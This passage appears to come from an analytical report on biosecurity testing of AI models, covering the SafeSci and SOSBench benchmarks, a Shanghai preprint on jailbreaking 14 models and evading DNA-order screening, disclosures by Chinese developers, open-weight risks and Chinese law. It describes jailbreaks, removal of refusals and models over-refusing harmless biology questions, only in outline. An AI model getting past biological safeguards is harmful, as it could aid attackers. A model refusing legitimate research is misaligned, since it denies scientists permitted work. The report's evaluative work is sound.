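These are also the first biological safety figures in this line of work for the laboratory's own models, which the 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues left out. Intern-S1 refused fewer than half of the harmful requests, and Intern-S1-Mini refused harmful and harmless questions at nearly the same rate. Both models were built for scientific work, where users are especially likely to have good reasons to ask about hazardous biology, so distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones matters more than usual.

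Zhu and colleagues overstate Intern-S1's performance on knowledge. Their discussion ranks it first, with 82% accuracy across all seven fields, well ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, but their results table puts Gemini 3 Pro first with 80% and Intern-S1 second with 76%. They also credit Intern-S1 with a clear lead in generating harmful compounds, although Gemini 3 Pro did better on seven of the eight measures. They may have based the discussion on an earlier run and forgotten to update it, but both mistakes favour the model built by the laboratory that collaborated on the study.

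The biology knowledge scores are also strange. Llama 3.1 8B, which was among the weakest models in the 2025 evaluation, ties for first place with 75%, while GPT-5.2 gets 26%, well below the 50% expected from guessing on true/false questions. Refusals can't fully explain GPT-5.2's score, because it refused only 13% of the harmless biology questions and scored 73% in chemistry and 81% in medicine. Perhaps the scoring program could not read some of the answers. Whatever the cause, these scores are not a reliable way to compare how much biology the models know.

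### Training models to refuse

The 2025 report left open which safeguards would move a model out of the yellow zone. SafeSci partly answers this, since Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three small open-weight models, adjusting their behaviour with a short round of further training on SafeSci's examples.

Refusals of harmful biology requests rose from 41% to 95% in Qwen3-8B, from 37% to 90% in Qwen3-14B, and from 55% to 86% in Llama 3.1 8B. But accuracy on harmless biology questions fell in all three models, from 56% to 42%, 65% to 45%, and 75% to 42%, respectively. In chemistry and medicine, the same training improved both refusals and accuracy. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that in biology the models did not learn to distinguish knowledge from risk and became too quick to refuse.

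Some of the improvement in the safety rate probably comes from models avoiding the subject, which would drive away legitimate users. A developer who looked only at that rate would wrongly think the problem was nearly solved.

### Limits of the benchmark

While building the benchmark, Zhu and colleagues consulted researchers in several disciplines, who disagreed significantly about whether particular questions belonged under knowledge or risk. Zhu's team concludes that whether a scientific question is safe depends on its context, and invites others to re-sort the questions. But the benchmark has to give each question a fixed label, and a model receives no context beyond the question, which a vaccine researcher and an attacker could ask in the same words.

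The biology safety rate also covers more than biosecurity. The harmful requests include editing the genes of human embryos, which raises ethical problems and is illegal in many countries but is not a way to attack people. A model could improve its score by refusing those requests while still answering the ones about pathogens.

The generation tasks suggest that many of the models' answers to harmful requests would have been poor. When Zhu and colleagues asked six leading models for toxic proteins, even the best model's sequences matched the reference at fewer than one position in ten. A low match doesn't prove that a sequence is harmless, since different sequences can have similar functions, but it is some evidence that general models were poor at designing proteins at the time.

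The International Conference on Machine Learning lists *SafeSci* among its 2026 posters, so the paper has been peer reviewed, which the July preprint had not been when it appeared.

### SOSBench

SOSBench, which Chen and colleagues used in the 2025 evaluation, is American, though it is sometimes grouped with the Chinese benchmarks. *SoSBench* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) lists affiliations with the University of Washington, the University of Georgia, Western Washington University and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign.

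SOSBench contains 3,000 harmful requests, 500 in each of six scientific fields. Jiang and colleagues began with terms that American, United Nations and other international rules classify as hazardous. They replaced many of these with technical synonyms, so that a model would need some expertise to recognise the danger, and used a language model to write varied requests using these terms. They then tested 26 models and counted the answers that broke common usage policies. DeepSeek-R1 gave such answers to 84.9% of the requests, and GPT-4.1 to 50.3%.

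These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers chose the requests. They tried each one on three small models with weak safeguards and kept only those that drew a harmful answer from at least one model. A failure rate of 84.9% therefore does not mean that DeepSeek-R1 would answer 84.9% of all dangerous scientific questions.

Refusal rates from different benchmarks are also not interchangeable, because they can depend more on the choice of questions than on the model. In the 2025 evaluation, Llama 3.1 8B refused 74% of the biology requests in SOSBench and 55% of those in SafeSci, while Qwen3-32B refused 19% and 44%, respectively.

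### The July 2026 preprint

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models have rapidly saturated all the publicly described biorisk benchmarks, meaning that the leading models score too high for the tests to separate them. It adds that even benchmarks designed to capture practical laboratory skill miss much of the complexity of real work.

On 20 July 2026, a team led by Shanghai AI Laboratory posted *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The paper makes the same complaint and promises to go further by testing models' answers in the wet lab. It reports that the team could overcome the safeguards on many of the 14 Chinese and Western models in biological tests.

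Six of the models come from Chinese companies: two from DeepSeek and one each from Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and MiniMax. Neither version of the laboratory's risk report included a biological score for Moonshot AI or MiniMax. The other eight models come from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. None of the 14 is an Intern model.

The team took 100 questions from SafeSci and 200 from SOSBench. The SafeSci questions have the same problem as the full benchmark, but to a greater degree. The team drew 20 questions from each of five kinds of task, two of which concern gene editing in embryos or reproductive cells, so 40 of the 100 questions are not about pathogens or toxins. The team also used SafeSci data to prepare its tests, which may make the results on the SafeSci questions look stronger than they would on unfamiliar ones.

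If someone can get past a model's trained refusal to help with embryo editing, the safeguard has still failed, and the model's other refusals are suspect too. But the rate at which such attempts succeed does not measure uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could already do.

### The claim about physical validation

In the paper's abstract, He, Hu and colleagues write that selected designs "can be physically realized under controlled experimental settings". In the introduction, however, they write that they did no physical synthesis, for biosafety compliance, and that established protocols confirm that the models' outputs are actionable. They also cite "wet-lab results" in the ethics section.

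If the team made nothing hazardous, the abstract claims too much. The evidence is then a set of designs that passed checks on a computer, plus the team's judgement that a competent laboratory could make them. That judgement may be right, but a design that looks plausible to a prediction program can still fail when someone tries to make it, or not do what the program predicted. Established protocols show only that people can make things of this general kind, which was not in dispute.

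The difference matters because the physical step was supposed to be the paper's advance over written tests. Without it, the paper covers only knowledge and design, the early stages between idea and harm, for which there was already plenty of evidence.

The Shanghai team was right not to make anything hazardous, because that would have created some of the danger it was warning about. Researchers can study part of the question without doing so. Earlier in 2026, Brady, Lee and colleagues at RAND tested how well AI agents could handle the step from a digital design to physical DNA. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a blog post about their report, gives the main result in its title. The Shanghai team's general worry is therefore credible, but its own paper supports that worry much less than the abstract suggests.

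### The call for removal

On 2 August the biodefence newsletter *Five Things* (2026) described the preprint as "very concerning" because of its abstract. Its writer had read the paper closely but still could not tell whether the team had synthesised something dangerous without oversight, which he said might deserve investigation under the Biological Weapons Convention. He found no laboratory data in the paper and hoped this meant that the team had synthesised nothing. He also told arXiv, which hosts the preprint, that it might want to take the paper down.

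His suspicion about the treaty looks weak, because the team says it did not carry out the synthesis and the treaty permits work for protective purposes. But his concern is understandable, since the abstract describes the synthesis as done. A team working with hazardous biology needs to state exactly what it made, because careless wording can look like an admission.

His technical criticism is stronger. The team claims that some designs would escape the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, but according to the newsletter, the team had no access to the suppliers' screening systems and used a rough substitute. The real checks might well catch a design that the substitute misses. He also thought it was probably good that Chinese laboratories were working on AI biosecurity at all, and aimed part of his criticism at preprint servers, which publish papers with little oversight or editing.

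The case for removal does not depend on whether the synthesis happened, because a paper that describes a method can help an attacker even if it leaves out the resulting designs. He, Hu and colleagues recognise this risk and warn in their ethics section that others could reuse published attacks. They say they redacted sensitive sequences and instructions. They also set out the arguments on both sides, that publication might be like handing out lock-picking tools and that it might do more good than harm if it leads to stronger protection.

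That second argument holds only if somebody fixes the problem. One comparison is a study of AI and DNA screening covered in WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. David Relman, a researcher at Stanford University, called the work laudable because the researchers found both a weakness and a way to address it, but he was still uneasy about how quickly such problems are arriving.

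### Disclosure and what it can fix

He, Hu and colleagues say they followed coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which in software security means telling the maker about a flaw privately and allowing time for a repair before going public. They write that they engaged the relevant developers before release and gave them defensive recommendations. They do not name the developers, say how much notice they gave, or report any repair. Neither the team nor the developers appear to have responded publicly to the criticism, so the team's account of the disclosure is the only one available to outsiders.

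The procedure also works poorly for open-weight models. Advance notice cannot fix copies people have already downloaded, so it mainly helps the next version. According to the preprint, the AI-45° Law is especially important for such models. This also applies to Shanghai AI Laboratory's own work, since it releases open models.

If the team believed it had found a weakness in DNA suppliers' screening, the suppliers needed to know before publication, but the account of the disclosure mentions only model developers.

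The preprint endorses a 2026 open letter, signed by leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, that calls on governments to require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA and keep records of them. This recommendation is more defensible than the claim about physical validation, because screening works regardless of which model a customer used, even if that model's own safeguards have failed.

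## Biological safety testing of open-weight models from Chinese companies

The Chinese companies whose models the Shanghai team tested in July decide for themselves what to test before a release and how much to publish. So far they have published far more about hacking than about biology. The clearest exception is Tencent, which announced a biological test result when it launched its Hy4 model in November 2026.

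### What the companies publish

DeepSeek published an early safety report in September 2025, in the supplementary material to its *Nature* paper on the R1 model. The company reported testing R1 on public and in-house safety benchmarks, in several languages, and against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. It rated R1's own safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and considerably better when combined with the separate risk-control system on DeepSeek's service. DeepSeek also warned that further training could weaken a public model's protections. The tests covered many kinds of harmful answers but did not measure how much R1 could help someone with a biological task.

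Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 without reporting any safeguard results, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights of the next version, GLM-5.3, in August. Those steps addressed software security and gave outsiders no information about biological safety.

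Moonshot AI has been similarly selective. NVIDIA, which offers Moonshot's Kimi K3 on its platform, lists the model's training data as undisclosed, so outsiders cannot tell whether Moonshot removed hazardous biology from it. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it explained in some detail how it had reduced the model's hacking ability. Maier (2026) reviews the launch post at length in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* but mentions no similar effort to reduce the model's biological capabilities.

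Alibaba, by contrast, unveiled its latest Qwen flagship without releasing the weights. Ding and Anderson link this to official Chinese concern about hacking, including a proposed export ban on some AI tools, but Alibaba may also have commercial reasons for withholding the weights.

Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that Tencent says it tested Hy4 and found that the model could not meaningfully make harmful biological experiments easier. According to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026), the company puts the model well below its high-risk threshold for biology. Neither report gives the threshold or the scores. UA.News' *Tencent unveils Hy4 AI model with cyber misuse safeguards* reports that Tencent says Hy4 has substantial biological knowledge but is less able than some leading models to design open-ended experiments. This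 is plausible, since Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 tests showed a similar gap between knowledge and practical skill.

At launch, Tencent (2026) promised to release the weights within days, along with system cards, which describe how a developer tested a model. A useful card would report which tests Tencent ran, whether the testers first removed the model's refusals, and what score would have stopped the release. Without those details, readers cannot verify Tencent's assessment that the model is "well below" the threshold.

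The table covers each company's latest flagship model where the evidence allows. A company marked "None known" may still have done testing, but kept the results private or put them in a technical document that outside accounts do not mention.

| Company | Model and date | Company's biology result | Biological threshold | Safeguard reported | Outside biology test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro, April 2026 | None known | None known | None known for biology | CAISI tested the refusals of a V4 model |
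| Alibaba | Latest Qwen flagship, reported November 2026 | None known | None known | Weights withheld | None known |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | None known | None known | Hacking data removed from training | None known; CAISI tested the older K2.6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | None known | None known | Security review before release | None known; CAISI tested GLM-5.2 |
| MiniMax | Model in the July 2026 preprint | None known | None known | None known | The Shanghai team's preprint |
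| Tencent | Hy4, November 2026 | Low risk, no scores at launch | Mentioned, no figure at launch | Offensive hacking data excluded | None known |

The gap may exist partly because Chinese developers are used to a different kind of test. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology that compares Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks. Foreign benchmarks tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intent, whereas Chinese ones focus on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. A company can therefore do well on the Chinese benchmarks without asking its model about pathogens.

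Attitudes may be changing. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in Hong Kong in November that models would soon be capable enough in biology to do harm. Tencent is also the company that published a biological finding, which suggests that Chinese developers can discuss the subject openly if they choose to.

### The 2024 commitments

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the December 2024 safety pledge. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models and be more open about the models' capabilities and limitations. The pledge is voluntary and does not require biological testing or commit a company to withhold a model that performs poorly on a biological test.

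Zhipu had already made a more demanding promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, when it joined Western companies in signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Signatories agreed to publish a framework with thresholds for severe risks and to explain what they would do if a model crossed them. No such framework from Zhipu is publicly known.

The evidence that companies have kept the December pledge is patchy. DeepSeek's safety supplement and Z.ai's security review are both consistent with it, and both companies may have done more in private. But Z.ai released GLM-5.2 without safeguard results 18 months after the pledge, which is hard to reconcile with a promise of transparency. Outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept its promise to red-team unless it describes the tests. For biology, a company could reasonably withhold the questions and the most worrying answers but still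 publish the type of test, the date, the overall result and the decision that followed.

### Outside tests

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, dated 8 July 2026, is the most informative government test of a Chinese model's biological safeguards. CAISI asked the model a private set of sensitive biological questions, both directly and with publicly available jailbreaks. It scored how often the model complied and how many relevant details it gave. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, but less often than the other Chinese models tested, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6.

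The jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, so a person who gets a model to comply may still learn less from it. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so an entirely wrong answer could score as highly as a useful one.

CAISI tested the American and Chinese models under different conditions. It tested the American models as the public uses them, with the developers' extra filters switched on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without those kinds of filters, as a person who had downloaded them would. This is a fair comparison of what a user can get, but it doesn't show whether Z.ai trained its model to refuse less than OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. CAISI adds that results on Z.ai's own service might differ.

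CAISI is not neutral either. Its tasks include assessing what it calls adversary AI systems and promoting American leadership in AI. It publishes its methods, but others can't easily check a private set of questions, and a second evaluator with a different set would help.

Other government tests of Chinese models have mostly left out biological misuse. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on hacking, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The science questions included some biology, but they tested general ability, and CAISI reported no test of misuse or refusals. In July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute worked together on *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only hacking.

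People could easily misuse two estimates of how far Chinese open-weight models are behind the leading models, because neither is a measure of biology. In July 2026 the British institute estimated a gap of four to seven months, based on cyber tasks. CAISI's estimate of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro combines all five of its subjects.

In CAISI's tests, the gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 was much larger in hacking than in science. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of a set of difficult hacking challenges, and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, they scored 74.5% and 79%, with overlapping margins of error. The Chinese models could therefore be closer to the frontier in biology than in hacking, but the science questions may also be too easy to separate the best models.

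The DeepSeek evaluation also shows why outside checks are useful. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models released two months earlier, but on CAISI's tests it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. A company has a reason to choose tests that make its model look capable when advertising it, but less capable when testing for biological risk, since a low score makes a release easier to defend.

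SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tests whether models refuse dangerous biological questions. Its benchmark sorts questions into three levels of risk and penalises a model both for answering dangerous questions and for refusing harmless ones. Refusal behaviour varied greatly between models. A model could become safer without refusing more harmless questions, which SafeSci's retraining had failed to achieve in biology. The strongest safeguards were in a few closed models, and SecureBio points out that these safeguards do little good if an equally capable open-weight model will answer.

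SecureBio also combines several biology benchmarks into a single capability score. Its *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* explains that some newer models score lower than their predecessors because they refuse more questions. A low score caused by refusals is partly reassuring for a closed model, because the refusals also protect the public, but it could be seriously misleading for an open-weight model, because a user who removes the refusals regains access to the capability. When SecureBio compared GPT-5.5 with leading open- and closed-weight models in April 2026, OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter, which gives a better idea of what GPT-5.5 can do.

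Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the main Chinese source of regular test results. It covers biology, chemistry, hacking and loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. In *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI describes it as the first platform in China devoted to catastrophic risks. Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse improved in early 2026 but loss-of-control safety had stagnated.

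Concordia AI has no model of its own to defend, but its platform relies on standardised tests, which do not measure a model's effect on a real person. No outside group is known to have run a wet-lab trial of whether a current Chinese model makes beginners better at laboratory work.

### What changes when a developer releases the weights

A company that runs a model on its own servers can check who the user is, filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and close accounts. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the safeguards the developer trained into the model, mainly its tendency to refuse certain requests.

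Users can also remove a model's refusals. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, describes tests of several open-weight models. Her team found that the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that their safeguards were trivial and cheap to remove. CAISI did not test any model with its refusals removed, so it calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse these models.

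Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. That is about right for anyone who can modify GLM-5.2 or find a modified copy. It is too strong for a casual user who types a dangerous question into the unmodified model, which held up moderately well against public jailbreaks.

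Developers cannot monitor how people use open-weight models on their own machines, which may matter as much as the loss of filters. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned the accounts and reported them. Anthropic could do this because the conversations ran through its own service.

A developer can't take back an open-weight release. If Moonshot discovered next year that Kimi K3 was much better at biology than the company had thought, existing copies would still work. While the developer of a hosted model can release it based on today's tests and correct a mistake later, the developer of an open-weight model also has to allow for better tools, further training by strangers, and undiscovered ways of drawing out the model's abilities.

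These points are about access to a model, which Guerra stresses is only one small step towards an attack. The biological danger of open weights therefore depends on how much a model helps with the later steps, which nobody has measured well for the Chinese models. Removing the safeguards makes little difference if the model helps only a little, but if it helps a lot, a safeguard that the user can switch off is not enough.

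### The case for open weights

Anyone can inspect an open-weight model, which is an advantage for safety research. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers without needing Z.ai's cooperation. The SafeSci team could retrain models because it had their weights. With a closed model, outsiders depend on the developer for access and may not know when the developer changes the model.

Open models are also useful for defence. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, used GLM-5.2 to analyse a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents because the more restricted American models were less useful, according to The Standard. The closed models' safeguards had misclassified the investigation as an attack. Biologists could run into the same problem, since some closed models often refused SafeSci's harmless questions, and a vaccine researcher who kept getting such refusals would have good reason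 to prefer a model that answers.

In a July letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, asked governments not to ban open-weight models. They accepted that the risks were real but argued that defenders need tools as good as the attackers'. This argument is strong in software, where a defender who finds a weakness can often repair it within days. It is weaker in biology, because even if an open model helped scientists design a vaccine faster, they would still have to test, manufacture and distribute it.

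Price and independence matter as well, particularly in poorer countries. A university or hospital can run an open-weight model without sending its data abroad, and no foreign supplier can cut it off. Guerra describes open-weight models as a central part of the AI ecosystem. The largest ones require a lot of hardware, however. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up at least 1.4 terabytes even at four bits each, so almost nobody can run it at home. Most people who benefit from its openness will use it through a company that hosts it cheaply. The hardware requirements would also slow down a lone attacker, though smaller models keep improving and a hosting company may not add any filters.

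### Options between open and closed

One compromise is to remove dangerous material before training. This leaves less for an attacker to recover than training the model to refuse, which keeps the knowledge in the model. Some developers already filter biology data this way, and in 2025 SecureBio supplied lists of dangerous biological topics for the purpose.

Moonshot's work on hacking gives an idea of how much filtering training data might reduce a model's dangerous abilities. The company removed security-related data from two stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and compared the result with a version trained without the filtering. On an internal test of exploiting software weaknesses, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered version solved 81.0%. Nobody has independently verified these figures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new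 Kimi model*.

The failure rate doubled, but the filtered model still succeeded four times out of five and outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot traced the ability partly to security material scattered through its general data. The ability also builds on ordinary coding skill, so it is hard to remove without making the model worse at coding. Some of the most dangerous biological knowledge might be easier to remove, because it is specialised and rarely comes up elsewhere. But much of what a person needs to know for laboratory work is ordinary technique, which a developer could not remove without making the model useless to biologists. An agent with internet access could also look up some of what the developer left out.

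Moonshot also stated a rule that its open-weight releases should not extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Such a rule would work less well in biology. The public can use the most capable closed models only with filters and account checks, so a slightly less capable open-weight model without working safeguards could still give an attacker new capabilities.

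The other obvious measure is to test models before their weights are released, and Chinese companies' release schedules already leave some time for this. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their assessment on 23 July. They could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, but they showed that outsiders can produce useful results in a week. Moonshot left a similar interval for K3.1 Pro, and Tencent planned a shorter one for Hy4.

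A biological test before the weights are released would be much more useful if the developer gave testers a version without refusals, since attackers can make one themselves. The testers would also need enough time to try the model with laboratory software as well as on written questions. The company would have to be willing to delay the release if the results were bad, which no Chinese developer is known to have promised for biology.

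Developers and testers would also have to agree on what counts as a bad result. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Concordia AI have set up a working group on biological evaluations, with technical help from SecureBio. According to NTI, it includes organisations from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that develop or run these evaluations. A shared method would let a company such as Tencent publish results that outsiders could compare with other developers', without publishing the dangerous test questions.

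If a model did badly in testing, the developer could still offer it as a hosted service and release a smaller or more heavily filtered version, or give the full weights only to vetted institutions. Alibaba, a leading Chinese open-weight developer, has kept its latest flagship model closed. Guerra doubts that anyone will build safeguards that users cannot remove, and recommends obstacles at several points on the path to an attack, including the purchase of synthetic DNA.

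## China's rules on AI, pathogens and biotechnology

Chinese law regulates dangerous biological work in some detail, but mainly through rules on laboratories, materials and the people who handle them. The official documents that connect AI with biological weapons are guidance, and a company that ignores them faces no direct penalty. No public Chinese rule is known to require developers to test a model for biological risk before release, or to withhold a model with poor safety results.

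| Instrument | Issuer and date | Legal force | Main content | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Law | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress; in force April 2021 | Binding | Organisations grade biotechnology research by risk and need approval or a filing for the riskier kinds | Fines, bans from the field, criminal liability |
| AI provision in the Cybersecurity Law | Same body; in force January 2026 | Binding law without detailed duties for developers | State support for AI, ethics norms and risk monitoring | None of its own |
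| Interim measures on generative AI services | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and other departments; August 2023 | Binding | Security assessment and algorithm filing for some public services | Warnings, orders to correct, suspension of the service |
| AI ethics review measures | Industry ministry and other departments; 2026 | Administrative rules | Ethics review of sensitive AI projects | None known for biological misuse |
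| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre; September 2025 | Guidance | Keep weapons-related data out of training; grade AI risks | None |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | TC260; September 2026 | Guidance | Match safety measures to the level of risk | None |

### The Biosecurity Law

China's legislature adopted the Biosecurity Law in October 2020 and amended it in April 2024, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The English text in China Daily's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020) is the original version, so some details, such as ministries' responsibilities, may have changed.

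The law classes biotechnology research and development as high, medium or low risk, depending on the potential harm to public health, industry, agriculture and the environment. Anyone doing this work must determine its risk level and monitor it for changes. Only organisations legally established in China may do medium- or high-risk work, and they must get official approval or file a record. They must also assess the risks and plan how to prevent and respond to accidents.

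The legislature let ministries decide which activities belong in which grade. In the commentary *Biosafety Law*, the lawyer Zhou Hanshuo explains that the authorities would issue the criteria and lists later, and that the field had mainly relied on the science ministry's 2017 measures. These lists matter for AI because the law's chapter on research does not mention it. A ministry could plausibly classify using a biological design tool to alter a virus as high-risk research. Developing a general chatbot with extensive knowledge of virology fits less well, since it is not biotechnology research in the ordinary sense.

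A company that does prohibited biotechnology work faces a fine of 1 million to 10 million yuan. If it gained at least 1 million yuan from the work, the fine is 10 to 20 times the gains. The people responsible can be banned from the field for ten years or for life. The fine for failing to follow the national safety rules for permitted research is much smaller, at 20,000 to 200,000 yuan.

Article 61 bans biological weapons and helping others to acquire them "in any way" (China Daily's translation), which is broad enough to cover help through software. But the article lists assistance alongside instigation and financing, which suggests deliberate help. A developer that released a general model to everyone would probably argue that it did not intend to help anyone acquire biological weapons. No Chinese developer is known to have faced such a case.

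Article 62 may be more useful. It requires government departments to publish lists of organisms, toxins, equipment and technology that could be used for bioterrorism, and to supervise the listed items. If "technology" can include software, the departments could add a specialised AI tool to the lists without waiting for a new law.

### Laws and measures on AI

China's legislature added an AI provision to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the provision brings AI governance into statute and gives later rules a legal basis, but sets no detailed duties. AI Safety in China likewise calls the amendment mainly a policy signal that creates no new binding obligations for AI developers. It therefore gives companies nothing specific on biological risk.

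The interim measures on generative AI services have more practical effect. A company whose public chatbot could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. However, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies control over politically sensitive content as the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and jobs playing a smaller part. So a model could probably pass the assessment without anyone measuring how well it troubleshoots a virology experiment.

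Since December 2023, China's general rules on ethics review have required organisations doing sensitive research in life science, medicine or AI to set up ethics committees. The industry ministry consulted on AI-specific measures in August 2025, which led to the 2026 measures. A committee could ask what a model with strong biological ability might be used for, but it is unconfirmed whether the final measures require it to ask about weapons. Either way, an internal committee would be judging its own employer's product.

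Chinese regulators sometimes treat AI and biology as a matter of research ethics. On 1 September 2026, Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said that AI had lowered the barriers to entry in fields such as biology and genetics. Global Times' *Top cyber regulator warns AI risks including algorithms opacity, OpenClaw-like agent hijack* reports that she warned of a greater risk of research ethics violations as a result. That concern would cover a scientist who edits embryos without permission, but someone who wants to start an epidemic poses a different problem because they have no reason to submit their plans for ethics review.

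### The AI Safety Governance Frameworks

The clearest official warning about weapons is in Framework 2.0, which TC260 and the emergency response centre published in September 2025 under the CAC's guidance. It lists "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons" among the dangers of AI. According to China Daily, the drafters say that developers often train models on broad datasets that may contain basic knowledge of these weapons. They also worry that extremists could obtain such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers.

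They propose excluding sensitive data about high-risk fields, including biological weapons, from training. This is sensible, but it does not stop a model from retrieving dangerous documents.

Framework 2.0 also grades risk by how intelligent an AI system is, what it is used for, and how widely it is used. The claim that applications for designing pathogens fall in the top grades is unconfirmed. Sheehan and Singer describe the three factors but give no biological example, and they call the system "relatively high-level". Even if the claim is right, a top grade would create no legal duty by itself, because the drafters leave each sector's regulators to adapt the grades and write their own rules.

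The grading is also hard to apply to open-weight models. A regulator can grade a hospital's diagnostic program because its use and number of users are known, but a developer that publishes a general model's weights knows neither. The drafters recognise that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, but their only countermeasure is to strengthen the assessment of how flaws spread from one model to another. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, with good reason, because a model that is good at biology can be dangerous without having any flaw to pass on.

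TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement, describes an updated list of risks and revised technical and governance measures but gives no biological details. A commentary in OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, describes five levels of risk in the new version and a plan for detailed rules in each industry. Much of the new material concerns AI agents and robots. According to the commentary, the framework is supposed to lead to national standards, then to industry rules, and finally to company practice.

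Other parts of the government pay uneven attention to biology. A November 2025 white paper on arms control linked AI to the misuse of chemicals but made no such link in its section on biology. Concordia AI cautions against reading much into this, since the government may have wanted to highlight its leadership of an international workshop on AI and chemical safety. In September 2026 the state security minister, Chen Yixin, listed six risks from AI. The list, reported in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, includes political security, hacking and military uses but not biological weapons.

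### A hypothetical open-weight release

Suppose a Chinese company has trained a general model that troubleshoots virology experiments as well as a specialist does. It plans to offer the model as a chatbot and publish the weights a week later.

Framework 2.0 advises the company to remove data related to biological weapons during training, but no regulator is known to check the training data for such material. The company may also have to submit the project for ethics review, but the reviewers would have no maximum biological test score to apply to the model.

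The company would probably need to complete the security assessment and filing before opening the chatbot to the Chinese public. This is its clearest legal duty in the case, and the CAC could stop the service if the company did not comply. But the duty applies to services offered to the public, and it is not clear that uploading model weights for others to run counts as one.

If the company ran a wet-lab trial to find out whether the model helps beginners with laboratory work, the Biosecurity Law would apply directly. The company would have to grade the experiment and, if the work was medium- or high-risk, get approval or file a record and assess the risks. A trial with harmless organisms would probably need little of this. Still, a company that tests its model in a laboratory takes on legal duties it could avoid by testing nothing. I think this is the strangest feature of the current rules,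 although the controls on laboratory work are reasonable in themselves.

China does not require anyone to approve a model's weights for biological risk before release. Its standards let developers commission outside safety assessments and envisage outside bodies and researchers auditing open models, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The assessments are optional, and a later audit would come too late to prevent the release.

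New export controls on AI do not appear to close this gap either. Concordia AI describes them as "not the end of open weight" in the headline of its 29 October briefing. Officials could perhaps still ask the company privately to wait, and outsiders might never hear about it.

Once the weights are public, Chinese law still restricts what a user in China can do with the model's advice. The law bars individuals from running pathogen experiments or buying equipment and biological materials on the control lists. Violators face fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. Rules on synthetic DNA may add another obstacle. But these controls do not protect against someone who downloads the model in another country, where controls may be weaker.

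### Whether standards are enough

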